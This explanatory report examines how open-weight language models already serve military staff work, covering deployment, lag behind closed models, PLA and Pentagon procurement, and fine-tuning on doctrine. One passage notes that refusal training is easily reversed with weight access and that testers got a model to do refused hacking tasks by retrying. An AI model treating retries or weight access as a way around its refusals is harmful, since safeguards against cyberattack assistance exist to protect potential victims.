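# Military and intelligence tasks that near-frontier open-weight language models already serve

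## Open-weight models and how a military runs them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them, and these are called closed models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters have been published, so anyone can run and modify it on their own machines. The most capable models at a given date, called frontier models, have mostly been closed. The best open-weight models reach the same level some months later.

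Much of the daily work of armed forces and intelligence agencies consists of text. Linguists translate foreign documents. Analysts sort open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is material from public sources such as news, social media and commercial satellite images, and is unrelated to open-weight models. Staff officers summarize reports, plan the movement of supplies and write memoranda. A language model can attempt all of this. The practical question is whether the work requires a frontier model, or whether a near-frontier model, one that matches what the frontier could do roughly three to twelve months earlier, already does it well enough. This matters because if a state gave up frontier training, the training of models more capable than any that exist, its armed forces would still have the open-weight models that anyone can download today. How much military capability the state lost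 by stopping would depend on how much of the work those models could not do.

### What a state holds once it has the weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what output it gives for an input. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the real continuation, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The weights stay fixed after training, so a downloaded model is a set of large files, and using it means doing arithmetic with the numbers in them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond DeepSeek* that anyone with the files can run the model outside its developer's app or online service and keep control of their own data.

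The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers, ban some of them, or retire a version, but it loses this control over a model once it publishes the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the loss as permanent because people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. The study also says that those who run the model benefit, because no data goes back to the developer and the developer cannot change or withdraw a model they depend on.

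These are practical advantages for a defense ministry. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the Pentagon could run open models on its own infrastructure without certifying an outside model developer, and that several contractors could compete to maintain a system if they could all see the weights. It also noted that the performance of some closed models had drifted over time. CSIS called its evidence preliminary, and the paper argued for open models on supply grounds without testing whether they do military work well.

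The holder can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, specialized set of texts) or distill it (train a smaller model on its outputs). Built-in refusals are a weak obstacle. AISI notes that access to the weights often makes refusal training easy to reverse. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by trying again a few times.

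Developers usually don't release the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data information that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. A state with the weights can run and adapt a model, but it cannot rebuild it from scratch and has to wait for someone to train and publish the next generation.

### From download to a working system

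Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, provides the model files and the commands for starting the model. An administrator downloads the files on an ordinary internet-connected machine and reads the license, since terms differ. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own license, while Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 were released under standard licenses that allow broad use and modification. The administrator also needs the server software and every program library it relies on, because a machine without an internet connection cannot download a missing piece later.

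The files then have to reach an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Someone carries them over on a drive or sends them through a device that passes data in only one direction. Security staff scan the files and compare checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) to confirm that nothing changed on the way. They also have to review any code supplied with the weights, because one published way of loading Kimi K3.1 Pro turns on a setting that lets such code run on the machine. A scan can find malicious code but not unwanted behavior that training put into the weights, which staff can look for only by testing the model.

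On the closed network, a server program loads the weights into the memory of graphics processors, the chips that do the arithmetic. Moonshot AI's page gives instructions for one such program, vLLM, which needs one command to load the model and make it available at an address on the local machine. Requests use the format that OpenAI made common, so a unit can often move an application from a closed model to an open one by changing the address and the model's name. If the hardware is too small, the administrator can choose a smaller model or use quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

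A model in this state has no access to the unit's orders, reports and manuals, so retrieval supplies them. Software cuts the unit's documents into passages, and a second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists, and gives them to the language model along with the question. The answer can then cite the passages, which makes it easier to check. In 2024 CSIS found open models well ahead on the standard measures for this conversion step.

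Retrieval can only find what somebody wrote down and filed, and no model can make up for records that nobody collected. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, gave an example from the Marine Corps in Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (May 2025). The databases might show that an aircraft changed its route, but the reason was in a chat system from which nobody collected data.

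The last component is the user interface, usually a web page with a text box, a button for uploading documents and a log-in that limits each user to the files they may see. A careful unit also tests the finished system against known results. *how far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, warns that bugs in commercial hosting sometimes degrade an open model in ways that are hard to notice. The analysis discusses this as a problem for benchmark scores, but a military that hosts its own models takes on the same risk.

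### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed to hold a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers commonly use 16 bits per parameter, and quantization often reduces this to about four.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | 80 GB processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 16 | 41.8 GB | 1 |
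| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 4.25 | 11.1 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 16 | 5,600 GB | 70 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

The small model in the table is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists its file size as 12.8 gibibytes, or 13.7 GB. This is more than the 11.1 GB given by the simple formula because OpenAI quantized only the largest group of parameters to 4.25 bits. Those 19.1 billion parameters take 10.2 GB, and the remaining 1.8 billion, at 16 bits, take 3.6 GB. The model runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, such as a good laptop. The larger gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB processor.

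People can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they cannot run it locally on a single machine with consumer graphics cards, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, published by the Chinese technology outlet IT Home. Both Kimi K3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-20b use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters to produce each fragment of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion. This saves computation, but all the parameters still have to be in memory. The text that the model is working on also takes up memory, and long documents or many simultaneous users can increase the total substantially.

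A headquarters with a server room can therefore run the strongest open model, but a unit in the field cannot. Tadross argued in Nextgov that troops facing heavy jamming may be unable to radio a distant command post, and that a smaller model on a laptop would still speed up their planning. Scale AI sells such systems, so this is a supplier's view. Smaller models also lag further behind the frontier. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

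### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores major open-weight models on a common index and measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first scored as high. As of December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a score Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. The gap is therefore about three months for a military willing to use Chinese weights and about six for one that insists on American ones. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Laboratories may have reached these levels earlier with unreleased models, which Raschka's method cannot count.

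The lag also grows with every day without a new release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later. This matters more for an air-gapped network than for most users, because the installed copy falls further behind until someone carries over a newer one. A unit that installed a model three months behind and replaced it once a year would be using a model fifteen months behind by the end of that year.

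Other estimates of the average lag are close to Raschka's. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the mean lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Estimates for single skills vary more. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI also measured a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

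Even within cybersecurity, the gap depends on the task. On 70 short exercises run by AISI, the previous version, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it warns against applying either figure to other skills. Still, the pattern fits the common experience with these systems that an early error in a long job spoils the later steps, so small differences in reliability have large effects on the outcome.

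The measured gap depends as much on the choice of test as on the choice of skill. *how far behind are open models* draws on 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons. It found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, probably because public questions, or similar ones, end up in training data. The team speculates that the gap is larger still on real work, but it also lists reasons why the private figure could be too high, including the faulty hosting mentioned above and the partial access that some closed-model developers had to the private questions. A military's own forms and reporting formats are not on any public benchmark, so the private figure is probably the safer guide to the gap on them.

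Kimi K3.1 Pro's rank varies widely between leaderboards. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on a different index from the one Raschka used, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three closed flagship models at 53. On Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on records of real working sessions, 问舟 found that it ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall.

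A lag in months also doesn't show how much the difference matters for a given task. The lag is irrelevant if both models can translate a weather bulletin without error, but a model six months older may fail completely at a task that frontier models have only just become able to do. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a market in which closed models keep opening up harder and more valuable tasks, while the cost of a given task drops sharply once an open model can do it. The newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that open models will spread in repetitive automation, which is a fair description of much staff work.

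Mozilla's stronger claim, that either kind of model does the job on tasks under eight hours, is too generous. It rests on the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and no headquarters would accept a clerk who failed that often. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks a model can handle. A reader's comment under *how far behind are open models* cites 58 minutes at a success rate of 50 percent for an older Kimi model, but only 15 minutes at 80 percent.

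### What "good enough" means

A model is good enough for a task if its output meets the task's existing standard after the usual checks, so that a better model would change little in the result or the time spent. That standard does not rise when a laboratory releases a stronger model. Users have long chosen models on this basis. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that DeepSeek's models attracted users in early 2025 because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and adequate for many purposes, rather than because they were the best at everything.

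A near-frontier model can be good enough to write up a battalion's weekly vehicle maintenance meeting. Suppose a clerk needs 40 minutes to do this, and an officer spends ten minutes reading the write-up before signing it. The model produces a draft from the clerk's notes in one minute. The officer finds a misspelled name and a wrong vehicle number, and corrects both within the usual ten minutes. A frontier model might have got the name right and saved the officer half a minute.

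The judgment would be different if the officer signed without reading, or if the draft contained mistakes that officers tend to miss, such as a plausible repair date that nobody mentioned at the meeting. It would also change if finding the mistakes took longer than writing the minutes by hand. A contract shows that a military wants a model, and a large number of users shows that it uses one, but neither shows how well the model does the work.

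### How researchers score the models

Watching and timing staff as they correct drafts would give the most direct evidence. Few researchers do this, and most published tests use one of three easier methods.

The traditional way to score a model's translation or summary is to count the words it shares with a reference answer written by a person. BLEU, the usual score for translation, calculates what share of the single words in the model's text also occurs in the reference, and does the same for pairs, triples and runs of four. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, lowers the result if the text is too short, and reports it on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the model's text.

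Neither BLEU nor ROUGE measures meaning. Suppose the reference translation is "The convoy did not reach the bridge before dawn." A translation that drops the word "not" reverses the message, yet it scores about 61 on BLEU and 89 percent on ROUGE for single words. "Sunrise came and the vehicles were still short of the crossing" is correct, but it scores 0 on BLEU and 22 percent on ROUGE because it shares only the word "the" with the reference. Over thousands of sentences, these scoring errors partly even out, and the scores can separate poor systems from decent ones. They are much less useful for comparing two good systems or finding the rare error that would mislead a commander.

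Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark objectively. But with four options, guessing alone earns 25 percent, and picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. A model can pass an exam on supply regulations and still write an unusable supply order. Published questions can also leak into training data, which would help explain the difference between scores on public and private benchmarks. Developers often report their own results, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that the US government's testing center found that many leading models performed differently when tested independently.

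In the third method, a second language model grades the answers. It receives the question, the answer and a list of criteria and returns a mark, or it compares two answers and picks the better one. It can grade free text and recognize a good paraphrase, at a tiny fraction of the cost of human graders. But model graders tend to give higher marks to long and confident answers, and often to those written in a style like their own. They are also poor at catching false statements on subjects they handle badly themselves, which may well include specialized military matters. The best safeguard is to have qualified people grade a sample of the same answers and to publish how often their grades match the model's.

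## What armed forces have asked for and what they chose

Armed forces rarely publish tests of the language models they use, but some publish what they want to buy. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) posts many of its requests to suppliers on a public procurement website. Since at least October 2024, the PLA has named particular models in some of these requests, most of them open-weight. The Pentagon has instead given its staff closed models from American companies. Neither military chose freely between open and closed models, so these records don't show that the PLA found open models good enough and the Pentagon did not.

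### What the PLA has asked for

In 2023 and 2024, the PLA published more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal, which are notices that describe what a buyer needs and invite companies to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined these requests and found that most had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The researchers read this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. The PLA also seemed to be looking for companies outside the traditional defense industry. CSET's definition of "AI-related" includes autonomous vehicles and virtual reality, so only some of the requests concern language models. The collection ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the company famous.

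Two later publications deal with language models directly. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the PLA had requested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, the speech-technology company iFlytek and others. On November 20, two committees of the US House of Representatives released a joint report. Their investigation was mainly about American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees also examined PLA purchasing records, which the Indian news agency IANS describes one by one in its article on the report, *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

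| Date of notice | Models named | What the buyer wanted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Models for a military office network, adaptable on site | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek "and other large models" | A cyber range, where staff practice attacking and defending computers | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100 processors for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling | McFaul and Bresnick |
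| August 2025 | DeepSeek | One system for translation, information extraction, question answering, document generation, flight path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents, developed on a network without internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with writing and checking medical records, and with clinical decisions | IANS |
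| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

The two cyber range notices may belong to one project, so it is safer to count them once. In both, the military asks for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". It may have advertised the same work twice, or the two publications may have dated one document differently.

The August 2025 request comes closest to ordinary staff work. Four of its six functions are text tasks that a single general model can attempt. A few years earlier, the unit would probably have bought a separate product for each. The other two need additional software because DeepSeek's main models handled only text at the time. Whoever wrote the request evidently expected an open model to handle all four text tasks, but may not have tried the model first. McFaul and Bresnick mention no required accuracy.

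The May 2025 request is more informative about model size. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB of memory and one with 32 billion needs 64 GB, so three H100 processors with 80 GB each could hold both, but the laboratory asked for sixteen. It may have wanted the rest for other calculations or for fine-tuning, which takes several times as much memory as running a model. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, since DeepSeek released a model of that size in January 2025. If so, a PLA laboratory doing specialized research asked for a model well below DeepSeek's best, along with enough hardware to run a much larger one.

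The October 2024 notice shows that the PLA's interest in such models started before R1. GLM is the model family of Zhipu, the Beijing company that trades abroad as Z.ai. At that time Zhipu published small GLM models and kept its strongest ones closed. Because a developer can also install a closed model on a customer's own servers, the notice doesn't show which kind the buyer would have received. The same uncertainty applies to iFlytek, whose main models are closed. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are clearer cases, because large versions of all three are open-weight.

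Several of the 2026 notices name more than one model. The medical buyer would accept DeepSeek or Qwen, and the project on the isolated network listed four families from four companies. A buyer who needed the small gain in performance from the best model would insist on that model. These buyers seem to have wanted any of several decent models that would run on their own machines. This weakly suggests that all of the models were good enough for the task, but the committees selected the notices, and a buyer may also list several models to keep suppliers competing or to avoid depending on one developer.

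The people who report these documents have an interest in what they show. McFaul and Bresnick argued for limits on China's access to American chips, two days before a House committee was due to discuss bills on the subject. The two House chairmen want the government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence because Probasco and colleagues give no references for individual requests, since the PLA's notices are no longer online and the material is sensitive. Nobody has given a reason to think the quoted notices are false, but the people quoting them chose the examples that made the PLA look most eager and most dangerous.

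### How many tenders and who won them

The most detailed study of DeepSeek's place in PLA procurement came from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months in which buyers explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They also noted that the PLA's procurement platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million over six months, so even a hundred DeepSeek notices would be about one in 45,000. Most of the other notices presumably have nothing to do with computers, so this fraction is a poor measure of DeepSeek's importance within military AI, but it does show that the DeepSeek notices describe a small amount of activity in a very large organization.

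A Reuters investigation carried in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen. This count overlaps with Jamestown's, so adding the two would count some tenders twice. Jamestown gave Reuters its report in advance, and Reuters could not verify all of the tenders Jamestown had seen. Both counts also miss any unit that asked for "a large model" without naming a brand.

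DeepSeek's lead over Qwen in 2025 probably had as much to do with reputation as with quality. DeepSeek's R1 had been a national success a few months earlier, and Cheung and Lau write that Chinese commentators celebrated it as a political achievement and a step toward "algorithmic sovereignty", so DeepSeek was a safe choice for an officer to request. By 2026, according to the notices in the House report, buyers were naming Qwen alongside DeepSeek.

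Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for tools built on DeepSeek. The wider pattern in military AI is different. CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, and eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties. Both findings can be right because they cover different years and products. Adapting a free model is also work that a small software company can do, while building radar or a satellite takes a large manufacturer.

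One of the largest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, shows how little an award may reveal about the model. Cheung and Lau report that its defense contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi, were all for AI hardware, and that its machines run mainly on Huawei's processors. As one would expect when the weights are free, the money goes to servers and installation, and the buyer can later put a different model on the same servers. The size of such a contract is therefore much better evidence of the military's demand for computing power than of its opinion of DeepSeek.

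### Doubts inside the PLA

Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Its supporters include researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and at the Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute. A NUDT paper cited by Cheung and Lau claims that DeepSeek's design uses about 40 percent less energy in training than GPT-4-class models, with equal accuracy. A second Chinese paper puts DeepSeek at about one-eighth of GPT-4's size, small enough for drones. Both comparisons are uncertain because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training energy when it released the model in 2023, so the papers had to rely on estimates. Matching GPT-4 was also no longer remarkable by 2025, when the model was two years old.

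According to Cheung and Lau, even DeepSeek's supporters want the PLA to verify its claimed advantages in cost, speed and transparency first. Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. Cheung and Lau add that V3, which they call more compact, reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments. Defense research institutes have reported that response times fluctuate, results are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress, and the test samples were too small to support firm conclusions. Some analysts also worry about data leaks and about adversaries manipulating a model whose code is partly public.

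The comparison of R1 and V3 contains a mistake. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model, and both have 671 billion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, either one would need about 336 GB of memory, which requires five 80 GB processors. R1 is slower because it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Only the much smaller distilled models would fit on a vehicle. Such a basic error suggests that some people in the debate may not have installed the models.

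Most of the objections are about combat. A response that takes four seconds instead of one could matter on a drone but would hardly matter to a clerk. An officer who reads a draft letter can strike out an aggressive sentence. The complaint about small samples applies to paperwork too, since a few dozen good translations would not reveal an error that occurs once in five hundred translations. Unstable output is also a problem for any office that needs the same form completed the same way every time.

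Chinese police forces may offer a closer parallel to military offices. Cheung and Lau write that most police applications are still pilots and that officers use DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. They cite a book published in 2024, before DeepSeek's models spread through the Chinese public sector, so it is weak support for a claim about current use.

### The Pentagon's portal

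The Pentagon opened its AI portal, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first product on it. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on August 31, 2026. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (2026) announced the addition to staff a day later. "War Department" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. All three are closed products cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorization for sensitive but unclassified data.

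The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil, its version of ChatGPT, as support for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. This is much the same work as in the PLA's August 2025 request. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, file uploads and shared projects, and other features are to follow. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that one defense official uses Gemini to search sources and ChatGPT to write. The official wanted people to have several models so that they could use whichever they preferred for a task, but was describing a personal preference and cited no test.

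Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also ordered everyone in the department to start using AI, so the portal's high use is partly due to staff following orders. Fortune (2026) quotes a December memo in which Hegseth told staff that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day."

The Pentagon's preference for closed models doesn't show that open ones would have failed. It could buy the strongest models in the world from domestic companies that were eager to sell, while the federal government already restricted DeepSeek. In its report with the Select Committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. An American open model would have been about six months behind, so the Pentagon had little reason to choose one for a network that could run Gemini. The PLA could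 not simply buy ChatGPT or Claude, although AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes how PLA researchers trained Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. In practice, the PLA was choosing among Chinese models, and the best of those it could run itself were mostly open.

Claude's absence from the portal shows a risk of closed models. The Pentagon had planned to include it, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the department demanded access for all lawful purposes. According to Vincent, the department then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. In late August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the designation and the measures against Anthropic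 were "illegal and baseless", but Claude was still missing when the portal added ChatGPT and Grok. A military that runs downloaded weights avoids such disputes, and a developer has few ways to enforce a license on a classified network.

### The approval delay and the age of the model

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the product on February 9. In mid-June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported the planned launch date. The launch slipped by almost two months to August 31, 203 days after the announcement. Nextgov/FCW attributes the wait to months of security testing.

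That is close to seven months, about as long as open models lag behind the frontier by some estimates. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House Select Committee on China, cited Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Raschka's more recent figures are shorter, at 93 days for the best Chinese open-weight model and 177 days for the best American one. The Pentagon's own procedures may have delayed it as much as switching to open models would have.

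Whether that is true depends on which version OpenAI installed, and the name ChatGPT Mil does not identify it. If the testers approved the model OpenAI was selling in February and the company installed it, users started with a model at least 203 days old. But OpenAI may have updated it in the meantime. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported on August 4 that the company's latest models, the GPT-5.6 series, were available for government work through a different service, ChatGPT Enterprise. If ChatGPT Mil used the same series, staff waited 203 days for access to a model that may have been only a few weeks old.

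Open-weight models would have to pass security checks too. If every model took 203 days to approve, and the installed version stayed fixed during that time, a closed model would be 203 days behind the frontier on its first day of use, the best Chinese open-weight model 296 days behind, and the best American one 380. Open models would narrow the gap with closed ones only if they were approved faster. That is possible, since testers can examine a fixed set of files on their own machines, but the GenAI.mil record contains no open model for comparison.

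A military that regarded each month of model progress as vital would not have let a leading product wait from February to the end of August. Staff had Gemini, also a strong model, in the meantime, and nobody seems to have treated getting a second one for unclassified paperwork as an emergency.

The House chairmen are more alarmed about the gap itself. In the foreword to their report, they write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas of national security, above all cybersecurity. Their example is a September 2026 report by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that its developer had held back from general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so the example does little to refute the assumption. It also concerns hacking, where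 a small advantage may decide whether an attack works, so it is weak evidence about whether an office needs a newer model for its correspondence.

### What a purchasing record can prove

A request for comments, such as the May 2026 notice about four model families on an isolated network, is the weakest evidence of demand, because the buyer is still asking what the market can offer. A request for proposal shows firmer demand, and an award shows that the military has committed money to a particular supplier. Even after an award, the product may never arrive or may not work. Reuters could not determine whether anyone had filled a November 2024 PLA tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs, or whether all the products in the patents and tenders it reviewed existed.

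Demand can also have causes unrelated to how well a model works. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. An organization with that worry will buy prototypes even when it doubts them, because a small contract lasting a few months is a cheap way to test them. Thousands of small requests are good evidence that the PLA is experimenting, but the requests would look much the same whether most trials succeeded or failed.

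Purchasing records miss some use of open models. Airbnb told the House investigators that it runs customized Qwen models for customer support on computers in the United States, and both Airbnb and DoorDash said that they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA unit that already has servers can likewise run an open model without publishing a procurement notice. Public records also omit the PLA's classified purchases. The number of public tenders could therefore be higher or lower than the number of units that use a model successfully.

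Evidence of actual use comes from other sources, and there is less of it. *Moolenaar* (2026), a January press release from the House Select Committee on China, says that PLA systems use a DeepSeek model for which Nvidia had provided technical support, but it does not say what the model does there. The November report adds that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the two. IANS notes that the report does not say what the visitors discussed, so the visits could have been about anything from a purchase to an inspection.

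Claims about performance are rarer still. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University announced in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Even if the figure is exact, it measures only speed, not whether an experienced planner would have agreed with the assessments.

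The most useful procurement documents would be acceptance tests, in which the buyer sets a pass mark and records whether the product reached it. Repeat orders for the same tool would also help, since a unit that reorders a tool after a trial has seen it work. In CSET's data on awards, which come closest to this kind of evidence, 338 of the 1,560 winning organizations received at least two AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. But those contracts cover every kind of AI, and an organization's second contract may be for a different product.

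## Adapting a public model to military subjects

Armed forces seldom publish how well a model performed after they bought it, but researchers who train public models on military texts do publish test scores. In the best-documented case, this training closed a little more than half of the gap between a small model and GPT-5, OpenAI's closed flagship of August 2025, and the tests mostly measured what the models had memorized. The boldest claim, from the American company EdgeRunner AI, goes further than the published results support. The company says its adapted model, which has about 20 billion parameters and runs on a good laptop, equals GPT-5 on military tasks. If that were true, a unit could do such work without a server room or the support of a frontier laboratory.

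The usual reason for adapting a model is to teach it military vocabulary. In October 2022, the US Army's Research and Analysis Center used T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to summarize and sort documents on classified networks during a large Army experiment. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) reports that T0 often did well but struggled with Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment.

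### From manuals to a trained model

Park, In and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of such an adaptation in *SALUTE*, a project of two South Korean universities and the defense company Hanwha Systems. They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions.

They collected 8,119 public documents from the American armed services and removed duplicates, tables of contents and reference lists. Language models then rated 15,000 sample passages for usefulness, and a small program trained to imitate those ratings scored the rest. They dropped the lowest-scoring 15 percent, which left about 107 million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 80 million words. When they dropped 30 percent instead, the model did worse than with no filtering, so some dull or badly formatted passages evidently contained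 knowledge needed for the tests.

The first training stage, continued pretraining, applies the model's original training method to this raw text. For each token, the training program adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If a supply manual says "Class III supplies include petroleum," a model that gave "petroleum" a probability of 10 percent has a penalty of 2.30, and one that gave it 50 percent has a penalty of 0.69. This stage adds military terms and facts to the model, but the model still only continues text.

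Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs uses the same calculation as the earlier training, but teaches the model to answer questions. Park and colleagues used a larger open model, Qwen3-30B, to write 255,000 pairs from passages of doctrine (the official manuals on how forces operate) and ten years of military news. They mixed in general-purpose examples because a model trained on one subject tends to get worse at others. Without those examples, the model averaged 56.0 on general tests after this stage, instead of 61.7.

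Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. Park and colleagues used about 19,000 answers from their fine-tuning data as the better ones and had Qwen3-30B write fluent but flawed alternatives, with errors such as an omitted condition or two confused roles. They again added general-purpose pairs. Their method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself. Let *a* be the natural logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the probability of the better answer, and *b* the same for the worse answer. Training minimizes the penalty −ln σ(0.1 × (*a* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). At the start, *a* and *b* are zero and the penalty is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the penalty falls to 0.626. Because the penalty depends only on the difference between *a*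 and *b*, this stage teaches the model which of two plausible answers to prefer and adds few new facts.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Processor-hours | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | A model that continues text | – | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| Continued pretraining | 107 million tokens of military text | The same, with more military knowledge | 4 | 78.5 | 60.7 |
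| Fine-tuning | 255,000 military question-answer pairs, plus general ones | A model that answers questions | 102 | 85.1 | 63.5 |
| Preference training | 19,000 military pairs of better and worse answers, plus general ones | A model that gives fuller answers | 60 | 86.0 | 64.5 |

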